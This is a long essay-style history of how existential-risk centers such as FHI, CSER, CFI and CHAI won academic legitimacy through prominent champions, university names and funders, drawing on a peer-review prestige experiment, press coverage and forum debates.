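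Russell's concern developed within AI research. The first edition of his textbook, in the mid-1990s, already had a short section on what would happen if AI succeeded, but he became a public advocate much later. In May 2014 he published an article in the British newspaper *The Independent* with Hawking and two other physicists, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Russell was the only AI researcher among the four. They warned that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, and they named CSER and FHI among the few institutes doing serious research on the problem.

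In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell explained to general readers why he thought it dangerous to build machines that pursue fixed objectives. In 2021 he gave the Reith Lectures, the BBC's annual radio series. Both came well after Berkeley had accepted CHAI, so they cannot explain why it did. They do show that a senior computer scientist could keep warning publicly about his own field and still be given prominent platforms.

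At Cambridge, the champions lent their names to centers that other people largely ran. CHAI was Russell's own project, and its main funder, Open Philanthropy, chose it partly because of him. Open Philanthropy wrote that he appeared to be more focused on reducing the risks it cared about "than any comparably senior, mainstream academic of whom we are aware", and praised him as a communicator with a good reputation throughout the field. A funder has reasons to speak well of someone it is about to support, and Berkeley staff reviewed the page before publication. But the comparison is more informative than ordinary praise, because it implies that Open Philanthropy had looked for others like him and found nobody.

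Russell had co-written the standard AI textbook, but even with him in charge, Open Philanthropy was not sure that CHAI would succeed. It estimated a 50% chance that after two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would consider the center's reputation in the field reasonably good. This was a modest target for a center with such a prominent director, though slow hiring alone could have made the center miss it.

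Russell also brought colleagues to CHAI. Its launch list included seven other faculty members: Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths at Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan. All but Griffiths were computer scientists. A center with eight named researchers looks less like one person's project. Joining did not commit any of them to a view about catastrophe, since much of the planned research, such as teaching a machine people's goals by having it watch them, would interest someone who had never thought about extinction.

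He could not speak for his field. If no comparably senior academic shared his focus, most of his peers either disagreed or had other priorities. Experts with similar credentials took the opposite view. Rees mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought machines would never reach human-level intelligence.

### Bostrom as a junior founder

FHI began without a champion of this rank. Nick Bostrom founded it at 32, two years after he arrived in Oxford from Yale. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, he was a postdoctoral fellow at the time and had to rely on help from better-connected colleagues.

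Julian Savulescu, a philosopher who shared Bostrom's interest in human enhancement, told him that the IT entrepreneur James Martin was planning to pay for research at Oxford on the future. Bostrom, who had already met Martin, made his case to the university's fundraising office. According to a story that circulated at FHI, he also sat next to Martin at a dinner for big donors. Savulescu held Oxford's chair in practical ethics, so FHI had a senior ally in philosophy. But he had his own center to run, and his part in Ough's account ends with the tip about Martin.

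Derek Parfit, one of the most influential moral philosophers of his time, gave Bostrom intellectual company and some prestige. Bostrom and Anders Sandberg lodged in his house, and Ough reports that Parfit thought *Superintelligence* an important work. Parfit had also supplied one of the field's central arguments, that a disease that kills everyone is far worse than one that kills 98% of people, because it also prevents all the generations that would have followed. Price still used this argument in 2017. But Parfit's post was at a college, All Souls, so he had no vote on the faculty's appointments. He died in 2017, before FHI's relations with the faculty reached their worst.

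By then Bostrom was famous himself. Elon Musk and Bill Gates had praised his book, and in 2015 he briefed a United Nations committee. But Oxford's other philosophers don't seem to have been much impressed. An academic in another department told Ough they had the impression that the philosophers "didn't have much regard" for the institute. By all accounts Bostrom spent little time on relations with them.

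FHI's lack of an ally in the faculty became a problem after relations between the two soured. FHI asked Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to argue for more autonomy on its behalf to Oxford's vice-chancellor. According to FHI staff, this was poorly received. A respected professor in the faculty could have made the same request to colleagues informally, without a donor appealing to someone above them. Senior staff later explored moving FHI to a college or to physics, but neither move happened.

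It is hard to say how much difference a champion would have made to FHI. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked there before he went to Cambridge, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", and no professor could have defended every missed form and unpaid bill. The Global Priorities Institute, which also studied large questions in the same faculty, outlasted FHI, and Ough describes it as less zany and more academically legible. Ough relied heavily on former FHI staff, however, because the faculty's chair declined to comment. FHI also lasted 19 years after starting with funding for three.

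Bostrom also had advantages as a junior founder. He had no teaching duties and could give the subject all his time, which Rees and Price never could. Much of the work the champions defended was his. When CHAI opened, Russell called its research a serious attempt at "the essential task of our age" and credited the phrase to Bostrom.

### An experiment with a famous name

Researchers can rarely measure the effect of a famous name, because famous people usually do different work from everyone else. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) kept the work the same by using a finance paper that two of the study's own authors, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written together. Smith had won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at Chapman University in California, so their employer's prestige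 could not explain any difference.

The editor of a finance journal sent 3,299 invitations to review the paper. Some reviewers saw Smith's name on it, some saw Inoua's and some saw no name. The paper had never appeared online, so nobody could look up who had written it. The experiment produced 534 reviews, but the main analysis used only the 313 from people whose invitation had named no author, because a name in the invitation might have affected who agreed to take part. The results appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

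| Name on the paper | Reviews | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

Putting Inoua's name on the paper raised the rejection rate by about 17 percentage points compared with leaving it anonymous, and putting Smith's name on it lowered the rate by about 26 points. Smith's name also made people more willing to review. Of those who answered the invitation, 38.5% accepted when it named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua.

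When asked whether the subject was worth investigating, reviewers who saw Smith's name gave significantly higher ratings than those who saw no name, while Inoua's name made no significant difference. A famous author's name improved reviewers' opinion of the topic as well as the paper. This is the most relevant result for CSER, because Price and Rees hoped their own names would improve opinions of existential risk as a subject in roughly the same way.

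The experiment applies best to Russell, who was an AI researcher. Smith was a leading economist and the paper was about finance, so reviewers could reasonably take his record as a sign of quality. Rees was an astronomer and had no such record in AI. A test closer to his case would put a famous astronomer's name on a finance paper, and the effect might well be smaller.

A faculty deals with a center for years and learns whether its researchers publish and its managers answer emails, whereas an anonymous reviewer reads one paper and never has to work with its author. Most of a center's papers also carry the names of its younger researchers, who don't get the same help from a founder's fame. A famous name should therefore help most with a launch, a grant application or an invitation to speak.

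Other evidence on prestige is mixed. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts and found only weak signs that they favored high-status countries or universities. That study did not test famous individuals, so it does not contradict the Smith result. *The present and future of peer review* cites a computing conference where reviewers who could see names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors and by people at top universities and companies, but notes that such biases depend heavily on context. The Smith result covers only one laureate and one finance paper, so it cannot show how much Rees helped CSER, but it makes it plausible that he helped a good deal.

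### Borrowed expertise

CSER's academic founders, Price and Rees, both said they were not AI experts. In 2017, Price guessed that the existential risk from AI this century was between zero and 10%, then added, "I'm not an expert, I'm a philosopher", and explained that his estimate came mostly from talking to people who knew more. Rees said that scientists have no special status outside their own field.

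Their defense was that they were founding a center, not judging the technical question themselves. A founder has to find the right people and persuade a university to take them in. It is also unclear that being able to build AI systems, such as image classifiers, makes researchers experts on the long-term future of AI. Price liked to point out that experts in many fields predict little better than chance, and Rees noted that highly paid consultants had failed to foresee how fast mobile phones would spread.

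Even if nobody can predict the future of AI, that is no reason to trust an astronomer or a philosopher about it. Founders who are not experts also have to choose which experts to listen to. Price first heard the warning from an atypical source, Tallinn, who was already very worried. He later referred people to another, Russell, whom Open Philanthropy had singled out as unusually concerned for someone so senior.

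The centers had some protection against hearing only from believers. Margaret Boden, a pioneer of cognitive science in Britain, doubted that anyone would build a machine with general human-level intelligence this century or even next. Price nevertheless counted her as a great supporter of both Cambridge centers. A prominent doubter who thinks the question is worth studying may impress a faculty board more than another believer would, since nobody can accuse her of uncritical belief.

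### A few people in several places

The same few men had roles at several centers. Russell and Bostrom each ran a center of his own, advised CSER, and led a branch of CFI. A committee that looked at only one center would have found impressive names from other institutions, but might not have noticed how often the same people appeared at the other centers.

Depending so heavily on one person is risky for a center. In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a 1996 email in which he had made a racist statement about intelligence. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and forbade him to contact his colleagues or do any work for FHI. His staff wanted to know what would happen to the institute, but Ough heard that the university refused to discuss it with them because it was a matter for the director. In August, after seven months in which nobody at FHI could speak for the institute,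 the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere.

CSER had divided its work among more people. By 2017 its largest project employed five postdoctoral researchers, others had separate funding, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Catherine Rhodes handled much of the management. A scandal about one founder would have embarrassed CSER, but it could still have talked to its university.

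The retirement of these champions was easier to foresee. Price left the directorship of CFI in 2021 and is now an emeritus professor at Cambridge and Bonn. Rees gave up his last major public title, Astronomer Royal, in 2025, when the space physicist Michele Dougherty succeeded him (UK government, *Astronomer Royal*, 2025). Retired champions can still write and lecture. Price (2023), for example, responded to a *Washington Post* article that called existential risk from AI "a purely hypothetical risk" and quoted critics who said the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research". But emeritus professors no longer sit on the committees that allocate posts and rooms.

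Less famous people later took over the Cambridge centers. Stephen Cave, a philosopher and former diplomat who had been CFI's executive director from the start, became its director. In 2023 CSER appointed Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University, as its director. Bostrom was still FHI's director when Oxford closed it in 2024. Succession was less urgent at CHAI, because Russell was only 54 when it opened and had a permanent chair, but Open Philanthropy's judgment in 2016 suggests he would have been hard to replace.

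## What the names of Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley added

The founders of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) planned to use Cambridge's name as well as their own, and the university's name would remain after they retired. According to the centre, they set out in 2012 "to steer a small fraction of Cambridge's great intellectual resources", and of its scientific reputation, toward making sure that humanity has a long-term future. When the University of Cambridge announced the plan that November, Price asked what better place there could be to give these risks "the prominence and academic respectability that they deserve".

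A university can award doctorates, employ researchers on terms that other academics recognize and apply for public research money, whether or not it is famous. Some of what the centers gained from their hosts therefore did not depend on a famous name.

### Press, recruits, officials and grants

Press coverage came first, while CSER was still only a plan. Hui (2012) reported on it for the Associated Press on November 25 in *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*. By the next morning, Inquirer Technology (2012) had published the story in the Philippines under the same title. Hui began by asking whether computers could take over the world or whether that was just science fiction, and she took the question seriously because philosophers and scientists at Cambridge did.

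The evidence on recruits is more mixed. From 2018 FHI paid for doctoral students at Oxford whose work was close to its own, and Sandberg reports that they came from law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology. An independent institute would have had no such pool of students around it. Ough found that FHI's staff discussed leaving the university to escape its restrictions, but were reluctant to go because they were attached to Oxford. But some recruits came for the mission rather than for Oxford's name. Carrick Flynn, who had a law degree from Yale, began by volunteering for low-level office work.

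Officials also listened to researchers from these centers. Sandberg names eight people from FHI whom the UK parliament invited to present their work, and one of them, Allan Dafoe, also addressed a subcommittee of the European Parliament. Many of the invitations probably had more to do with Bostrom's bestseller, or later the pandemic, than with Oxford's name. A better example of the universities' names helping is a biosecurity workshop at the German Foreign Ministry in September 2014, which people from both FHI and CSER attended. *Superintelligence* had only just appeared and was about AI, so it is unlikely to explain why they were there.

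Academic grants required the backing of a university, though not necessarily a famous one. The European Union funded FHI's first major project, on human enhancement, from 2006 to 2008. The European Research Council later awarded FHI €2 million to study how people should make decisions under radical uncertainty. CSER's own application to the council failed despite Cambridge's name, but Cambridge was able to receive the Leverhulme Trust's grant for CFI.

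### The Terminator headlines

Some of the coverage in November 2012 was less sober than Hui's. The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* carried a picture of the Terminator, the killer robot of the films, and explained the plot. It ended, "Survival of the human race permitting, the centre will launch next year." The Mancunion, a Manchester student newspaper, treated the joke as the name of a department in *Cambridge to begin ‘Terminator Studies’*. In the technology press, ITPro ran *Cambridge University boffins to combat rise of the machines* and Slashdot ran *Cambridge University To Open "Terminator Center" To Study Threat From AI*.

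Reporters copied from each other, so these headlines were not independent judgments of the plan. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) drew on the BBC report and added "believe it or not". Steven Hill, a columnist in the small Canadian town of Squamish, also drew on the BBC report in *Robot uprising to be studied*.

Metro's *Hasta la vista humanity* (2012) shows why reporters found the story so funny. It opens by saying that people expect certain kinds of research from Britain's top universities, and that a paper on robots taking over the world might not be one of them. The joke depends on Cambridge's reputation. The same plan from an unknown group in an office park would not have seemed incongruous, and there would probably have been no article.

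The name attracted ridicule, but it also got the argument into print. Below its picture of the Terminator, the BBC quoted Price's warning about "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us". *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction* (Coghlan, 2012) was a serious report that quoted Rees near the top. In a French article, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk put on its website in English, the writer noticed exactly the rise in status that Price was hoping for, and declared that the destruction of humanity by technology had gone from disaster films to being a university discipline.

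Most of the mockery was about AI. Hill found three of the four dangers on the BBC's list "perfectly reasonable" but wondered whether the idea of a robot uprising was "batshit crazy". One Slashdot reader thought AI was the least likely of the center's four threats to kill everyone, "seeing as it doesn't exist". Cambridge's name and CSER's wider program gave the center some protection from mockery but gave much less to AI, the subject that worried Tallinn most.

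Nobody can say how the press would have treated the same plan without Cambridge, and newspaper jokes are poor evidence of what scientists thought. Price wanted to win over respectable scientists, and for that, whether the university was embarrassed mattered more than the jokes. It does not seem to have been embarrassed. The university later joked on its fundraising page, *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*, that a philosopher, a software engineer and a scientist sounded like the first line of a joke.

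### Bostrom's poem about Oxford

Bostrom valued Oxford for a different reason, its tolerance of unusual work. In 2018 he wrote a poem, "FHI at Oxford", which Sandberg printed near the end of his report on the institute. The first half complains that Oxford is a creaky wheel that takes a thousand years to turn, with a thousand meetings, emails and rules to keep anything from changing. But the inefficiency leaves "spaces and hiding places for fragile weeds to bloom". The poem compares FHI to one of these weeds, and to a don in tweed who becomes a superhero at night. Bostrom asks why such an institute should not be at Oxford, where "our spandex costumes blend in with the scholarly gowns" and unusual habits are safe from ridicule because people still wear mortarboards.

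Price hoped that Cambridge's prestige would make a strange subject look serious. Bostrom argues that Oxford is already so strange that one more oddity hardly stands out. He may well be right about daily life there, since a faculty used to Latin ceremonies and medieval job titles has little reason to find a researcher of the far future odd. But this protects a center only while it goes unnoticed, and a center needs attention to influence governments.

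University affiliation also works better for a small institute. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* compared Oxford to a coral reef with many crannies where colorful fish can hide, and FHI to a fish that grew too big for its hole. According to Ough, FHI eventually became larger than the faculty that housed it.

Bostrom's fond poem is weak evidence that his colleagues were never ridiculed. Sandberg recalls that many of FHI's topics "once elicited sneers of derision". Oxford's name may have offered some protection from mockery, but it did not reduce the paperwork. Bostrom's fondness did not last, and he told Ough that he wished he had closed the institute in 2019 or 2020, when the rules were multiplying.

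### Two institutes outside the universities

Two nonprofits with similar concerns give some idea of what people could do without a university. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is in the city of Berkeley but has no connection with the university there. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who never went to college, co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It was publishing work on how to make advanced AI safe before FHI opened.

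MIRI could raise money from sympathetic donors, and its Singularity Summit attracted well-known speakers. It could also hire anyone it liked. Sandberg complains that FHI, at Oxford, found it impossible to hire people from outside conventional academic backgrounds. It could hardly have hired Yudkowsky, though it did invite him to speak.

Yudkowsky had much more trouble reaching academics. Oxford helped, because he spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks and wrote two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited and Oxford University Press published. MIRI also had no doctoral students and no professors to sit on university committees. A young researcher who wanted an academic career took a bigger risk by going there than by joining CHAI, where the work could count toward a Berkeley doctorate.

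In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, less than a tenth of what it committed to CHAI that year. Both organizations were in Berkeley and worked on the same broad problem, but only CHAI was part of the university. The university's name may explain little of the difference in funding, though, because Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about MIRI's research and a very high opinion of Russell, who led CHAI.

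The Future of Life Institute (FLI) got much further in much less time. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, founded it with Tallinn and others in 2014. In January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico that led to an open letter, signed by thousands of researchers, supporting work on safe and beneficial AI. Elon Musk then gave FLI $10 million for research grants. FHI's researchers received $1.8 million from the first round, so FLI, which was not part of a university, was funding research at Oxford within about a year of its founding.

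This is good evidence that a group did not need a famous host to assemble AI researchers or attract a very large gift. It is weaker evidence that universities were unnecessary, because Tegmark was a professor at one of the world's best-known universities and CSER helped organize the Puerto Rico conference. FLI also started late, when Bostrom's book was already selling well and the subject was easier to raise. It gave much of its money to people at universities, who had the posts and students to do the research.

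One group later worked both with and without Oxford's name. Dafoe set up a program on AI governance (how governments and companies should manage advanced AI) at FHI in 2017, and it became the institute's largest team. In 2021 it left Oxford to escape the faculty's restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. According to Sandberg, the move was a great success. By the time it left, the group had spent four years building a reputation at Oxford, and officials had begun to care about its subject. An established group could evidently manage without the name, but an unknown one starting in 2005 might have found it much harder.

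### Whether a university's name sways reviewers

The history of a few institutes cannot separate the effect of a university's name from the quality of the people behind it, but an experiment can come closer. *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes one run at WSDM, a computer science conference on web search and data mining. Some reviewers could see who had written each paper and where they worked (single-blind review), while others could see neither (double-blind review). Each paper went through both kinds of review, so Tomkins and colleagues could compare judgments of the same work.

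Reviewers who saw this information were more likely to recommend papers from top universities. Controlled experiments on the question were rare at the time. Google Research's *Understanding Bias in Peer Review* mentions only one classic earlier experiment, which Rebecca Blank ran at an economics journal in 1991.

The result is less secure than the study's design makes it seem. Suppose papers from top universities are somewhat better on average, and reviewers who cannot see names measure quality only roughly. If a paper from a top university and one from elsewhere get the same anonymous score, the first will tend to be a little better than its score suggests. Reviewers who see names could then prefer it on merit, and the analysis would count this as favoritism. The statistical test that Tomkins and colleagues used does not reliably rule out such false alarms, so part of the apparent advantage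 of a top university may be quality that the anonymous scores missed.

Later studies also found that hiding authors' names has limited benefits. Tim Pleskac of Indiana University led a field experiment, *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, on 530 conference submissions. Reviewers who saw the authors' names favored those with more senior coauthors. But only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same under both systems, partly because reviewers' ratings are noisy under either one. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (Information Matters, 2022) reported a weaker effect on prestige bias than the researchers had hoped for, and more disagreement among reviewers when they could not see names.

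The evidence makes it plausible that a Berkeley affiliation helps a borderline paper when reviewers can see it. This matters less for CHAI's papers at the leading machine learning conferences, which hide authors' names from reviewers, than for its grant applications and invitations, where the Berkeley name is always visible.

None of these experiments involved a subject that reviewers considered disreputable. The papers at WSDM were ordinary computer science, and the reviewers knew how to judge them. A university's name might matter more for a paper on AI risk, because a reader who cannot assess the argument has little else to go on. It might also matter less, if the reader reacts as Metro did and wonders what has happened to Cambridge. Researchers could test this directly by sending reviewers the same paper on AI risk, attributed to Oxford, a little-known university or MIRI.

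### Who lent prestige to whom

Users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, argued about whether FHI gave Oxford anything in return for the use of its name. The argument began under a post about Sandberg's report the day after the institute closed in April 2024. Hamish McDoodles asked why FHI had needed to manage its relations with the university, since it was bringing in prestige and money. Another user, Rebecca, was puzzled that anyone thought the prestige went in that direction. McDoodles soon conceded that Oxford would bring more prestige to anything it was involved in.

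A user called Linch maintained his position. He expected people to forget most academic philosophy, including most of Oxford's, but thought they might remember FHI's work. He saw prestige as roughly what influence becomes with age, as new money becomes old money. He thought Oxford would have gained more from FHI than FHI gained from Oxford if the university had let the institute thrive.

Rebecca replied that influence and prestige are different things. People can use an idea without knowing who came up with it, and respectable people may avoid mentioning someone who is very influential. This is a serious problem for Linch's argument, because although "existential risk" has become a common phrase, a minister who uses it may not know that Bostrom gave it its current meaning, and even one who does may not think any better of Oxford's philosophers. Another user, Arepo, added that an ordinary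 philosophy faculty would find admirers' lists of FHI's achievements short for nearly 20 years of work.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had run FHI's program for young researchers, suggested that FHI had borrowed prestige from Oxford and would eventually repay it with interest. He admitted that the metaphor was imperfect, because repaying prestige does not reduce the borrower's own. He meant something closer to a trade, in which Oxford's standing helped FHI early and FHI's would help Oxford later.

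Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had managed FHI before he helped start CSER, agreed that FHI had benefited from Oxford's reputation, particularly in the early days. But he thought Bostrom had known what the university was like when he chose it, and so should have either learned to work within its constraints or moved the institute elsewhere. On this view, FHI should have cooperated with Oxford to some degree at the time, and its later fame could not make up for failing to do so.

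Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought that a center could give up too much by cooperating with its host university. He argued that FHI had kept its independence and produced important ideas, while other institutes in its position gave in to pressure from their hosts, and he made clear his low opinion of CSER and CFI. He did not set out a full case, and Ó hÉigeartaigh rejected the judgment, but he said the two Cambridge centers had turned out quite differently from what he would have built himself. Ó hÉigeartaigh had been too junior to direct CSER as Bostrom directed FHI. The senior professors on CSER's board made it respectable but also had a say in what it did, and most of them did not work in the field.

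Ó hÉigeartaigh also thought Habryka was conflating two kinds of independence, since an institute can insist on choosing its own research questions and still fill in the university's forms. He advised anyone who intends to be weird in one respect to try to be easy to work with in others. This seems right to me about the forms, but it does not answer Habryka's worry about professors who want different research.

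FHI brought Oxford some prestige in return. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted Toby Ord's book at the United Nations. When Oxford closed the institute, it acknowledged FHI's "important contribution to this emerging field" and said other researchers at the university would probably continue the work. Cambridge went further, using CSER's work in a submission to the national research assessment. But a center can also damage its university's reputation. Ough describes how FHI's reputation suffered from Bostrom's old email and from its association with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire whose business collapsed in 2022 after defrauding its customers.

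Whatever credit the Future of Humanity Institute earned with politicians and the public went mostly to Oxford as a whole, while the Faculty of Philosophy handled the contracts, invoices and complaints. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the institute's remaining staff.

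## Who paid, and what their money signaled

Five years earlier, FHI had brought the faculty its largest donation ever, but the money does not seem to have persuaded Oxford's philosophers that the institute's work was good.

Funding pays for staff, and a competitive grant can also improve a center's reputation, because colleagues who know nothing about the subject can take the award as evidence that the work is sound.

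How strongly funding suggests that a center's work is sound depends on who provides it. Suppose a colleague thinks there is a 20% chance that a center's work is sound, and an expert panel then awards it a grant. If the panel funds 20% of sound proposals and 4% of unsound ones, an award is five times as likely when the work is sound. This raises the odds from 1:4 to 5:4, so the colleague should now put the chance at about 56%. A donor who already believes in the cause might support 90% of the centers devoted to it, whether or not their work is sound. A gift of any size from that donor should leave the colleague's estimate at 20%.

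Some donors are selective, and some panels judge a different question from the one that matters here. The centers' early funding is also hard to classify. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) made applicants compete for its 2015 grants, but only against other AI safety projects, and the money came from Elon Musk, who was already worried about AI. One of those grants paid for a joint Oxford-Cambridge center on AI strategy under Bostrom and Ó hÉigeartaigh, according to CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015). CSER had to submit a detailed application for its Templeton grant, but it is unclear which proposals, if any, it beat. Amlin, a reinsurance company, was paying FHI for research that the company wanted.

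| Center | Gifts and grants from sympathetic donors | Competitive grants | Hard to classify | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | James Martin, through his Oxford school, £2.5 million (2006–2014); private donors, about £985,000 (before 2016); Open Philanthropy, £1.6 million (2017) and up to £13.3 million (2018) | European Union (2006–2008); European Research Council, €2 million | Amlin, £0.9 million (2013–2016); FLI, $1.8 million (2015) | Sandberg |
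| CSER | Jaan Tallinn's founding gift | Application to the European Research Council failed | Templeton World Charity Foundation, $2,744,668 (2015–2018); joint FLI grant with Oxford (2015) | University of Cambridge; CSER |
| CFI | – | Leverhulme Trust, up to £10 million over ten years | – | Trinity College, Cambridge |
| CHAI | Open Philanthropy, $5,555,550 over five years | To Russell before the launch: Leverhulme Trust, $1.5 million over ten years; the US defense research agency DARPA, $280,000 | To Russell before the launch: FLI, $340,000 | Open Philanthropy |

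### FHI's donors and its academic grants

Academic funders usually prefer research that has prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home in some discipline. Sandberg concedes that FHI began with none of these. That did not deter James Martin, who thought this would be a "make or break century" for humanity and liked that the institute studied the whole of humanity's future. His school at Oxford gave FHI £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, roughly £200,000 a year, and another £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014 for a program on future technology. He also followed the institute's research closely and spoke up for it when he visited Oxford.

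Martin resembled the donor in the example who would have paid anyway, so a skeptical philosopher could learn little from his gift. But the money came through a university school whose director, Ian Goldin, expected researchers to explain how their work could change anything. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Ideas into action*, the school saw itself as a "kickstarter" for experimental research because funding councils struggled to support interdisciplinary work. The school has an obvious interest in describing itself this way, but FHI's early difficulties with academic funders fit the description.

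Sandberg attributes 60% of FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016 to the Martin School, 20% to Amlin and 20% to private donors. These percentages cannot cover all of its income, because they leave out the European and FLI grants he mentions elsewhere. Open Philanthropy (2017) reports that FHI was then spending about £1 million a year and got most of its funding from academic grants. The two accounts cover different periods, but FHI was clearly less dependent on rich supporters than Sandberg's percentages suggest.

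The academic grants, however, were for other subjects. The European Union paid for work on human enhancement, and the European Research Council for a project on decision-making under radical uncertainty. Approving these projects did not mean endorsing FHI's views on AI. FHI treated some of this work as a source of income. Sandberg recalls that, with the European Union's money, FHI tried to produce the promised "deliverables" while protecting time for the questions its researchers cared about. He also quotes a comment complaining that the lack of unrestricted funds forced FHI to "chase academic funding pots" and do less relevant research.

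Amlin's money showed that a business found FHI's thinking about risk useful, though this work also had nothing to do with AI. Insurers tend to use the same few catastrophe models, and Amlin was prepared to pay philosophers £0.9 million to help find out whether a flaw in those models could bring down many firms at once. As far as Sandberg knows, no company had worked with Oxford's philosophy department before.

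Open Philanthropy was the first very large funder to pay for the work FHI most wanted to do. Its 2017 grant of £1,620,452 in general support was meant mainly for reserves and new staff. FHI planned to put £1 million into its unrestricted reserves, which then stood at about £327,000. With more than a year's spending in reserve, it could offer jobs without waiting to hear about a grant.

The grant's investigator, Nick Beckstead, considered *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis of AI risk so far. He also had criticisms that an academic referee might make. Junior researchers got little supervision, and much of FHI's best work came from Bostrom, whose own research already had funding, so extra money might achieve less than its size suggested. FHI's limited expertise in machine learning might also reduce its credibility. Beckstead therefore would not fund just any work on AI risk. But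 his doubts were about how well FHI studied the subject, so the grant would have done little to reassure a colleague who doubted that anyone should study it.

The 2018 donation, of £13.3 million, was much larger than earlier ones. It included £6 million up front, with the rest earmarked for recruiting staff, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018). Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* gives a slightly higher maximum of £13,428,434 over three years and says the later money depended on successful hiring. Together, the 2017 and 2018 awards came to as much as £15 million, more than three times what the Martin School, Amlin and private donors had given in the previous decade. But under that condition, a faculty that stopped hiring could also stop the money, and a large part of the grant stayed unspent.

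In 2021, after the faculty had frozen hiring, Open Philanthropy recommended another $3,121,861 over two years for FHI's program for young researchers. It also recommended $400,000 for the institute's administrative costs and sent that money through a charity outside the university.

### How CFI won £10 million

Cambridge's grant for CFI was different because outsiders had chosen a proposal about the long-term future of AI over others. The money came from the Leverhulme Trust, a charity that was set up in 1925 under the will of the soap manufacturer Lord Leverhulme and funds research in all academic disciplines.

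The Leverhulme Trust announced its contest for new research centers in December 2014. According to the *Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015* (2015), the Trust wanted bold, "disruptive" research that drew on several disciplines and dealt with a topic important to society. It offered each center up to £10 million over ten years. Each UK university could lead one bid.

Because of this rule, applicants first had to compete within their own university. Fundermental's *Picking Winners* (2015), a blog post by a university research officer, describes one such contest. Academics had a month and a half to submit three-page outlines, and ten groups did so. A panel from across the faculties struggled to choose between them, partly because the proposals were good and partly because they had so little in common. The panel chose one, and the officer wrote to all ten groups with the result.

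Cambridge could also submit only one bid. It must have had many other ideas worth £10 million, and it chose one about AI that CSER and CRASSH had developed. That choice is at least as good a sign of acceptance as the grant itself, because Cambridge gave up its only chance to lead a bid on something else, whereas a university loses nothing by letting a donor pay for a small center. Cambridge may also have had to contribute, since Leverhulme centers have in the past needed significant in-kind contributions from the departments involved, according to the University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Centenary Research Centres 2027*.

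As Fundermental understood the rules, a center had to be so new that no equivalent existed anywhere in the world, and yet be "realistic". The study of AI's long-term effects had no established field behind it, which would have been a problem for most funders but was an advantage in this contest. The bid also looked credible because it included Russell, Bostrom and the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani.

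After the universities chose their bids, the Trust had to choose between them. The British Academy's *Leverhulme Trust* lists the Trust's general criteria as originality, importance, significance beyond a single field, and merit. Fundermental's *How Leverhulme assesses applications* (2009) describes a two-stage process for the Trust's ordinary grants. One or two members of a 35-strong panel of academics from all disciplines read an outline, and the Trust's director accepted or overruled their advice. Four referees then read the full application, two suggested by the applicant and two by the Trust. If the Trust assessed the centers in a similar way, scholars from other fields had much of the influence over the decision. The result would then be better evidence of CFI's broad academic appeal than of what AI researchers thought.

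The Leverhulme Trust (2016) listed CFI as one of four winners, alongside centers for forensic science at Dundee, the design of new materials at Liverpool and climate change mitigation at Sheffield. Newspapers had illustrated stories about AI risk with the Terminator three years earlier, and the award placed the subject among respectable fields.

With this award, the Trust was backing able people with an original question, and a referee could think CFI's question worth asking without believing in any danger of extinction. The Trust's director, Gordon Marshall, called the new centers a "vote-of-confidence" in the quality of British researchers. He used the same phrase for all the awards from that board meeting, which came to £70 million and included bursaries for ballet and drama students.

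Private gifts had helped make the bid possible. Tallinn's donation, which the University of Cambridge calls "generous" without giving a figure, paid to set up CSER. CSER's first postdoctoral researchers arrived in September 2015, only three months before Cambridge announced the Leverhulme grant, so the small organization Tallinn had funded probably did much of the work on the bid before it had a research staff. A gift from someone already convinced of the risk may do nothing for a center's reputation, but it can give people time to apply for grants that would improve it.

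The Leverhulme Trust's award also gave centers at Oxford and Berkeley a competitive grant to mention. Russell had about $1.5 million from the Trust, presumably for his branch of CFI, and FHI listed the Trust among its funders in 2017.

### Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding CHAI

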